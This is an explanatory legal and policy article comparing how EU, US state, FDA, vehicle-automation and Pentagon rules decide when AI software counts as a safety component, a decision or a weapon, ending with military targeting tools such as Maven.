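Under Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if it is used only for these purposes. In its summary, the European Parliament says that products with such functions will not automatically face high-risk duties if a failure poses no health or safety risk.

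The amendment changes little for the gas appliance or the heating schedule. A provider can now cite the words "user assistance" from the Act, but still needs to show that a failure would be harmless. The amendment may matter more where a failure would endanger only property. Article 3(14) mentions danger to property, but Article 6(1b) does not, so a provider might argue that an irrigation optimiser that could flood a warehouse is exempt.

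Under Article 6(1c), a product also no longer counts if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The European Parliament and Council also moved machinery to Section B. A vision system that stops a factory robot can still be a high-risk safety component, but its requirements will come from machinery law. The Commission has to add rules to that law that provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

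### Power grids, roads and data centres

Annex III separately lists safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission reads "safety component" more narrowly here than it does for products. Under its reading, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and so prevent or limit physical harm to people or property. This excludes systems that only inform, organise or optimise.

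Critical digital infrastructure includes cloud services, data centres and telecommunications networks, but the Commission's only high-risk example is software that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Software that optimises a network or predicts its load is excluded. A fault in cloud-management software could therefore take thousands of businesses offline even though the software is not a safety component. This fits poorly with the Act's recitals, which justify the infrastructure category partly by the disruption a failure could cause to social and economic life.

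Several of the Commission's examples come in pairs that are much alike.

| High-risk | Not high-risk | Difference the Commission relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Analyses traffic flow | The analysis does not directly change how traffic is managed |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | The operator's system only "enriches" decision-making |
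| Acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Patrols a heating plant as a robot | The robot can only detect problems |
| Detects worn parts whose failure could cause harm | Predicts maintenance needs for a gas pipeline | The pipeline's other safety systems keep working |

The traffic pair reflects a real difference in risk, because changing the lights incorrectly could cause a collision. The pipeline example is also reasonable if the other safety systems are good enough, and the Commission asks providers to take backups into account. The other two pairs are harder to defend. A pressure sensor, too, can only detect problems. Both grid systems inform people who make decisions, and the main difference is that one description names the critical functions. A supplier could leave those functions out of its description and sell the same software.

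The Commission is also inconsistent about human involvement. It says this does not affect whether a use is on the Annex III list, but an operator's check seems to help keep the grid software off the list. By contrast, the Commission classifies a translation tool for transport control centres and drivers as high-risk, although the tool only conveys information.

This part of the draft barely applies the failure test. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction in software that forecasts grid imbalances could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it still excludes the software because it sees no direct link to potential harm. However, Article 6(1b), which the legislators adopted after the draft came out, is not limited to products, so the Commission may need to give failure more weight in the final guidelines.

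### Cybersecurity software and unnamed customers

Under a recital to the AI Act, software used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component of critical infrastructure. The European Commission applies this to honeypots (decoys that attract attackers) and to software that looks for intruders on a power grid's communication network. The detection software runs separately from the systems that physically control the grid, so a fault in it would not switch anything off.

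The exclusion does not apply to regulated products. The European Commission says a cybersecurity component in such a product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. An intrusion detector could therefore be high-risk in a lift but not in a city's power grid. The danger from a missed attack depends on what the attacker can reach, and may well be greater in the grid.

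Classification also depends on the customer. The European Commission would count an infrastructure system as high-risk only if it is for an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. The same pressure-monitoring software could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another.

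The supplier may not know whether its customer is a critical organisation, because such organisations do not have to reveal their status. The Commission suggests that suppliers could meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or that the customer could demand compliance in its contract without saying why. If neither happens, a supplier could in good faith misclassify its software as outside the high-risk category.

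## When does a recommendation count as a decision?

A use on the AI Act's high-risk list stays there even if a person approves the system's output. Human approval matters much more under some other laws, which protect people against automated decisions. A company can argue that these laws don't apply because its software only makes a recommendation and an employee decides.

Courts and legislators have set different tests for when a recommendation counts as a decision. In Colorado, the software's output only has to affect the outcome. In the EU, a score can count as a decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. In California, the rules do not apply if a qualified person properly considers the case. New York City's hiring law and the US federal category of "high-impact" AI use their own tests. These laws mostly require notice, an explanation and, on request, human review.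 US law puts medical software and car systems that assist a person in a separate category with lighter requirements.

### A credit score that was itself a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics, and sends lenders a score. The dispute in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

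She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected the complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covered the score. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

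On a plain reading, SCHUFA had a good argument. The lender's refusal was a decision, but not a solely automated one if a bank employee made it. SCHUFA's solely automated score looked like a step before that decision.

The Court of Justice split the question into three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to be solely automated, and it had to affect the person significantly. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee's later review of the application does not change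 that, because the decision has already been made.

The court also considered what would happen if the score were only a "preparatory act". SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it would not have made a decision. The lender could not explain it either, because lenders generally do not have that information. The court thought this would leave a gap in protection and encourage companies to circumvent Article 22. The same reasoning could apply to other cases where one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

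As a result, SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Michalsons, a law firm, explains that the case went back to Wiesbaden for the court to decide whether German law authorises the scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, partly because the German provision regulates how a score is used but not how it is calculated.

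Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the Court of Justice based its judgment on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use scores, rather than on its own factual finding. The Court of Justice did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Following the score in "almost all cases" is enough, but following it in two-thirds of cases might not be.

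The result of the test also depends on the customer. The same SCHUFA score could be a decision when it goes to a bank that always follows it, and only information when it goes to a bank that gives more weight to payslips. SCHUFA could not tell which it was by examining its own software. The main advantage of a test based on use is that SCHUFA also could not escape the rule by calling itself a supplier of information.

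### How Colorado narrowed its test

Colorado's first test was wider than the European one. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. Even a minor factor could count as substantial if it came from an AI system, assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". Any recommendation about a person would qualify if somebody used it as "a basis" for the decision.

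The act's exclusions for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting patterns in past decisions closely resembled conditions in the AI Act's filter, but the act had no exclusion for preparatory tasks. It also excluded ordinary software such as calculators, databases and spreadsheets, but only if the software was not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Calling a ranking program a "database" would therefore not have excluded it if it was such a factor.

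These rules never took effect. The act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it was "pretty aggressive". On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law to replace the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than trivial, and must also affect the outcome. It can affect the outcome by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

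Changing the test from "capable of altering" to "affects" excludes systems that could have changed a result but did not. Suppose an interview panel reads a software report on each applicant and then chooses the person it would have chosen anyway. The old test would probably have covered the software, because the report assisted the panel and could have changed its choice, but the new test does not cover it.

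The new law also excludes tools that people use only to summarise, translate, organise or otherwise prepare information for someone reviewing administrative work. The 2024 act had no such exclusion and would have covered a summary that an official used as a basis for a decision. A language model that reduces a forty-page application to one paragraph strongly influences what the official learns. A court might decide that such a model does more than summarise, but the applicant would first have to find out what the summary left out.

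Names may also matter more under the new law. It excludes databases and calculators without the old condition about their role in decisions, but it excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning.

Chatbots that give consumers information are exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. An employer who ranked applicants with such a chatbot would probably lose the exemption, because the law counts the intent of any "person", not just the developer's.

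The 2026 law is wider than the 2024 act in one respect. The 2024 act, like the AI Act, covered only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The 2026 law covers any technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce output for a decision about someone, so a program with hand-written rules can count even if the company says it is not AI.

A developer has to give its customers documentation only for uses that it marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the product for, so the way it describes the product can free it from duties. Its customers, as deployers, are still covered if they use the output to influence decisions, however the developer describes the product.

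The law's requirements have also changed. Under the 2024 act, most deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, explains that the new law drops all three in favour of disclosure. A deployer must tell people that it uses the technology and, within thirty days of an unfavourable decision, describe the technology's role in it. The person can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, consider primary evidence, have authority to change the decision, and not "default to the system output". An employer could do all this without testing its software for bias.

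### Proving that an output had influence

To show that an output affected the outcome, a rejected applicant would have to work out what would have happened without it, and has little chance of doing so. The Colorado attorney general may therefore adopt presumptions. In August 2026, the attorney general published draft rules with two alternative tests for public comment, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

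An October draft used the second test. The fullest account comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that opposes part of the draft. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, explains that the draft presumes material influence if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is "consistent with the outcome". A company can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information or hard cut-offs that it applies consistently. For example, an employer that rejects everyone without a nursing licence could presumably show that it rejected an applicant because of the missing licence, not a low score.

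Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. If the software and a trained reviewer are both accurate, they will usually agree, and the presumption will apply even to a reviewer who ignored the software's advice. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption, and only it has the records. A reviewer who studied the file can write down the reasons at the time. The burden falls mostly on companies whose reviewers do not record their own reasoning, where an outsider has most reason to suspect that the software decided.

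Crenshaw would replace the presumption with factors such as whether the reviewer has authority, understands the subject, independently reviews information and can reject the result. That would bring Colorado close to California's rule. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the final version, the same day the law takes effect.

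### How California narrowed its rules

California's privacy law required the state's privacy agency to regulate automated decision-making but did not define the term. The agency's first proposal, in 2023, covered systems that facilitated human decision-making "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review. This would have included software that supplied one minor input among many.

The next drafts required software to have more influence on a decision before the rules covered it. In March 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) proposed covering technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it, for example by producing a score that a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor". By November, the output had to be a "key factor", according to the National Law Review. Both drafts exempted software with a minor role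 but still covered a score that mattered most to the person deciding.

The final rules of 2025 also excluded many of those scores. The new definition, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), covers only technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it. A business does the latter if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, human involvement has three parts. The reviewer must

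- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business cannot meet this test by telling an untrained employee to click "approve", but it judges for itself whether its reviewers meet the three conditions. If a reviewer meets all three, the score can be the main reason for every decision and still fall outside the rules.

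In comments published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, one commenter objected that the agency had power to regulate automated decisions but was trying, in the earlier wording, to regulate human ones. The commenter called "automated decisionmaking" a term of art from European privacy law. But the Court of Justice had by then interpreted the European rule to cover a score that a lender draws strongly on, so the comparison does little to support the objection.

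The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed all references to artificial intelligence. A commenter feared that companies would then call their algorithms AI to claim an exemption. The agency replied that the definition covers any technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, whatever companies call it.

The rules apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that meet one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. These businesses must give notice before they use the technology, and must usually let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's law has no size threshold and also covers non-profit organisations.

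### One score under four tests

Suppose a screening company sends a letting agency a score estimating how likely each applicant for a flat is to pay the rent. A clerk at the agency then decides whether to accept the applicant. The agency is large enough for California's rules to apply, and no special exemption applies. The clerk refuses 970 of every 1,000 applicants with a low score.

The table lists the tests from widest to narrowest. In the first case, the clerk looks only at the score. In the second, a trained clerk with authority to decide studies every applicant's payslips and references but still refuses 970. In the third, the same careful clerk refuses only 600.

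| Test | Looks only at the score, refuses 970 | Studies every file, refuses 970 | Studies every file, refuses 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed): "capable of altering the outcome" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, 2026, with the October draft rules: "affects the outcome" | Covered | Presumed covered for the 970, but the agency can use its records to rebut this | Presumed covered for the 600, but the agency can rebut this |
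| EU, after the SCHUFA judgment: "draws strongly" | Covered, and calculating the score is itself the decision | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| California, 2025: no "human involvement" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All four tests cover the first case, so the agency cannot avoid any of them by having a clerk merely pass on the score. The tests disagree most about the second case. Low scores lead to refusal almost every time, as they did with SCHUFA, but the agency could say that it relies on the payslips and only happens to agree with the score. The Court of Justice did not have to distinguish between following a score and agreeing with it. In California, the clerk's careful work decides the question, regardless of how often the clerk agrees with the score.

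The software, the contract and the number of refusals are the same in the first two cases, so someone has to observe the clerk to tell them apart. An authority applying the EU or Colorado test can at least start with the agency's figures, which are imperfect evidence but can be requested without watching anyone work.

### Medical advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review it before sale. In 2016, Congress removed some "clinical decision support" software from the definition of a device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must meet four criteria:

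- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from other equipment such as heart monitors;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports a health-care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition; and
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to "rely primarily" on it.

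The first criterion depends on the input, which a maker cannot change by describing the software differently. A program that reads X-rays is a device even if it words its advice as a suggestion. The third depends on the audience, so the same advice can be exempt when given to a doctor but not to a patient. The fourth resembles California's test in that both concern a person's ability to judge independently, but it depends on what the maker intends and what the software shows, while California's depends on what the reviewer does. Software that displays its reasons and their sources can meet the fourth criterion even if the doctor never reads them.

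Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software could meet the third criterion if it gave a doctor a list of treatment options, but not if it named one specific treatment. The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026 and now does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

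The change makes medical sense, because the old reading gave developers a reason to add inferior options to a list just to keep the exemption. But a single recommendation is closer to a decision than a list is, because the doctor can only accept or reject it. The FDA made the change through "enforcement discretion", meaning it still regards the software as a device but chooses not to apply the requirements. It could reverse that policy without a new law.

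A clinical assistant can also fall outside both federal and state rules. Colorado's 2026 law exempts medical devices under FDA oversight from most of its requirements, which avoids regulating them twice. But it also exempts most uses by health-care providers covered by federal health-privacy law, if they operate from within Colorado. If a Denver hospital used decision-support software that is not a device, the law would therefore require little more than a general notice to patients that the hospital uses advanced technologies.

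### Who is driving the car

Carmakers and regulators use a scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. At Levels 4 and 5, the system does not depend on a driver to take over.

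California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a permit to test or deploy a system on public roads if it is at Level 3 or above, but not if it is at Level 2. Mercedes-Benz obtained a permit in 2023 for a Level 3 system that drove on certain motorways at low speed. Companies that test automated cars in California have also had to report collisions and the occasions when a human driver took over. Under a 2021 order, NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, collected crash reports for Level 2 systems as well as those at Level 3 and above, but asked for reports of minor crashes only for the higher levels.

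A car's automation level depends on the role the manufacturer designs for the driver, not on how many manoeuvres the car can perform. A Level 2 car may handle city streets that a Level 3 car cannot. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" can steer through junctions, change lanes and stop at traffic lights, but Tesla tells drivers to supervise it at all times and classifies it as Level 2. Tesla therefore doesn't need a deployment permit for customers to use it in California.

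In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for thirty days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the finding that the marketing was deceptive, but it put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026, the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences.

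Companies that want to avoid review usually describe a product modestly to everyone, but Tesla described its software modestly to regulators and ambitiously to buyers. Under the EU's AI Act, such advertising could change a product's category. California treated it as a consumer protection issue and required the advertising to match the Level 2 classification. This helps buyers, who might otherwise trust the car too much, but it did not lead to any review of the software. If Tesla told drivers that they could look away, the same software would need a permit.

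## Why are military targeting tools not reviewed as weapons?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that sets out a special review for autonomous weapons, applies only to weapon systems. Software that finds possible targets and ranks them for an officer is known as decision support. It generally does not count as a weapon system, because it fires nothing and a person chooses what to attack. In early 2026, the US military used a great deal of this software to plan strikes in the war with Iran.

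The directive requires checks that include a legal review and realistic testing before a weapon enters service, but these do not automatically apply to decision-support software. Commanders must still obey the law of war whatever software they use, and the Pentagon has other ways of testing it. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within ninety days, and a House committee wanted to extend it to targeting software. By early December, the Pentagon appeared not to have published a new version.

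### Who selects the target

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, meaning who identifies the particular target or group of targets to attack.

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated. Some are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. These still count as autonomous because they do not wait for the operator's approval.

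A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may do almost everything else itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and homing in on the target. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which search for the target after launch. Crews have to fire these so that the missile's seeker is likely to detect only the selected targets, so the classification depends partly on the crew's tactics.

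An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected or selecting targets themselves.

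### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

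Before development, the officials check that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they look at results from tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review by the first approval and a full one by the second.

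The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so the officials can approve a fully autonomous weapon.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. The table applies the directive to some simplified examples.

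| System | Position under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into) attacks any tank it recognises, but an operator can call it off | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Yes |
| A ship's gun shoots down a salvo of missiles while a crew member watches | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon, used to defend a crewed vessel | No |
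| A gun on an uncrewed boat shoots at drones attacking the boat while an operator watches remotely | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon, used to defend an uncrewed vessel | No |
| A device disables enemy drones by jamming them and needs no approval | Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| An armed drone highlights vehicles, and the operator picks one to attack | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
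| Software at a headquarters ranks vehicles, and an officer picks one to attack | Probably not a weapon system, so outside the directive | No |

The defensive exemptions make sense because a crew facing twenty missiles has no time to approve each shot, and the gun aims at objects, not people. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review.

A weapon that is exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements. The armed drone in the table would need a legal review, realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and operators whose training the military has certified. The headquarters software would need none of these under the directive.

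The part of the military that wants a weapon also initially decides whether it needs senior review. A working group of officials can advise, but only when asked. The directive calls for a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt.

Outsiders have had little chance to check these decisions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 report by Congress's research service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. The military may have had no weapon that needed review, may have kept its reviews secret, or may have designed or categorized its weapons so that none needed review.

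### A more capable weapon in a lighter category

Whether the directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous depends on how the military intends to use it. If a weapon has both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, it needs senior review. But a weapon qualifies as semi-autonomous if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, even if its hardware and software would allow it to.

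Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril. It can find and track targets, coordinate with other drones and carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", which suggests a supervisor who can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described stricter control, with the operator deciding whether to attack each target. The Altius is therefore reportedly used as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could plausibly be an autonomous one.

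Requiring approval for every attack is a real restriction and may prevent the mistakes that the senior officials would worry about, so the exemption is not necessarily a trick. But the restriction may consist mainly of a software setting and a standing order, which are much easier to change than a missile's warhead. The directive generally requires senior review for turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, and it forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. These rules only work if someone notices the change and reports it.

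It can be hard to establish afterwards whether an attack drone acted autonomously. The design of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was not enough to settle this question about its use in Libya. Its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use there against supply convoys and retreating fighters, apparently without a data link between the drone and its operator. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drones were acting autonomously, which STM disputes.

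### The same software outside the weapon

Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or "systems that are not weapon systems". DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Horowitz defended the cyber exclusion by pointing out that several other policies govern those systems. It is less clear that other policies cover targeting software. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that existing law and policy have not kept up with the use of this software.

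In their hypothetical example, analysts ask a system to find targets in an area. Its AI agents combine intercepted enemy messages, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians about military movement nearby. The system returns a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks how to strike it, and the system suggests aircraft and munitions.

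The analyst then learns that the target is about to move, and asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The system reports that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and raises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh that harm against the risk that the target will escape. People make every formal decision in this example, but the software generates the options they choose from and estimates the harm they weigh.

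The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets and point them out to operators. The Pentagon has to test software that does this as part of the weapon if it runs on an armed drone. But if the software runs on a server and an officer passes its suggestion to a drone crew, the directive probably doesn't cover it, even though the same people could die.

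The term "weapon system" could be read more broadly to include targeting software. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines the term as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel needed for self-sufficiency. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is "related equipment" for the missiles it directs. But the same argument could be made about a radio or a weather forecast, and the directive gives no test for deciding which equipment is closely enough related.

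Extending the directive to targeting software would not by itself require review by the three senior officials. If an officer selects every target, the software would most naturally count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from senior review. Its users would still gain the directive's ordinary protections, such as legal review, realistic testing and interface requirements. The directive requires that the relevant personnel be able to understand and audit the technologies and data sources, which could matter a great deal for a ranked list of targets.

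### Maven and the war in Iran

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The current system combines data from many sources, marks possible targets on a map and helps staff match them with weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that it reportedly includes Anthropic's language model, Claude.

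The war with Iran, which the US military called Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had used "a lot" of AI decision support to plan strikes (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). He said planners used to propose a way of destroying one target, but now ask the software which targets to attack, which weapons to use and how to combine them.

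Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That averages one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once and may have prepared targets beforehand. The quality of the software matters at this scale because an error in one recommendation out of a hundred could affect ten strikes in a day.

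On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. NOTUS reports that the military had labelled the girls' school a military facility, reportedly because its data was out of date. Just Security cautions that it is not yet clear how much AI contributed to the strike. A planner using the same outdated data without AI could have made the same mistake.

The strike still shows a limit of reviewing only weapons. A missile can pass every test and fly exactly where it was sent, and still hit a school because the target information was wrong. If software contributed, it would be useful to know whether it checked the age of its data and whether it warned the person relying on it, which testing the missile would not show.

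Analysts and officials disagree about how to classify such software. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for using "any AI tool" lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require legal review of decision-support software as a "means or method of warfare". On this view, software could need review even if nobody would call it a weapon.

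### Weapons, means and methods

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its own policies require legal reviews of weapons, and Defense Department Directive 3000.09 applies those policies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

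The treaty does not define "means" or "method". The argument for including targeting software is that "method" must cover something "weapon" does not, and a new way of choosing a thousand targets a day seems to qualify. An army that adopted such software could change whom it attacks, how quickly, and on what evidence, without buying new bombs.

The argument against reviewing targeting tools as weapons is that commanders have long used maps, radar and intelligence reports to choose targets, and reviewing every improvement to them as a method of warfare would be impractical. Legal review also suits weapons better, because lawyers can ask whether a weapon is incapable of being aimed at a military target or causes unnecessary suffering. The lawfulness of a tool's recommendation depends on the particular target and on what the commander does with the recommendation.

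Both arguments have some merit, and a state could reasonably review only software that proposes targets or estimates civilian harm. A program that only schedules tanker aircraft would be exempt. For the software under review, a lawyer could then ask how often it mistakes civilians for fighters and under what conditions it should not be used. Those questions are narrow enough to answer before a war begins.

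The EU's AI Act does not require a review of military targeting tools either, because Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company makes or operates them. According to a recital, international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI, but it is unclear whether international law requires anyone to review decision-support tools. If a police force used similar software to assess suspects, the Act could apply and might classify the software as high-risk.

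### Buying software and buying a weapon

When targeting software does not count as a weapon, the testing it receives depends more on how the Pentagon buys it. A large weapon programme passes through formal decisions called milestones, and the directive requires one senior review before "Milestone B", when formal development begins. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the plans for testing major programmes in realistic conditions. By law, a major programme generally cannot go into full production until that testing is complete.

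The Pentagon has had a separate acquisition route for software since 2020. A team on this route is supposed to deliver something usable within about a year and then improve it continually. The Pentagon normally does not treat these projects as major programmes, however much they cost, though the test office can choose to oversee them. The military can also buy a licence for a commercial product, in which case much of the checking may concern cybersecurity.

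There are good reasons to review software differently from tanks. A tank's design may stay the same for years, whereas software can change every week, and a test of January's version may reveal little about June's. Applying milestones designed for tanks would leave soldiers with old software. But faster delivery also gives the project team more control over how much testing to do. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest guidance on what it calls "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September.

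The directive's testing requirements apply to weapons regardless of how the military buys them, and putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding it. So a service cannot avoid testing an armed drone by calling it an experiment. Classification as a weapon therefore matters most for products that the military buys quickly.

The label also affects what happens after an update. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change substantially enough to fall outside the approval. Semi-autonomous weapons need appropriate retesting when their software changes. The directive would not require either step if the Pentagon replaced one language model with another in software that is not part of a weapon system.

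In March 2026, the Pentagon moved to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a place in the department's budget and long-term spending plan. This makes its funding more stable and helps Congress see what Maven costs and ask questions about it. The status does not make Maven a weapon, since a payroll system can also be a programme of record. It also does not by itself require a legal review or a check of how well Maven distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

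### A contract limit on autonomous weapons

A company can try to limit military use through its contract, but those limits depend on the same categories. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies, including OpenAI, as Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* recounts.

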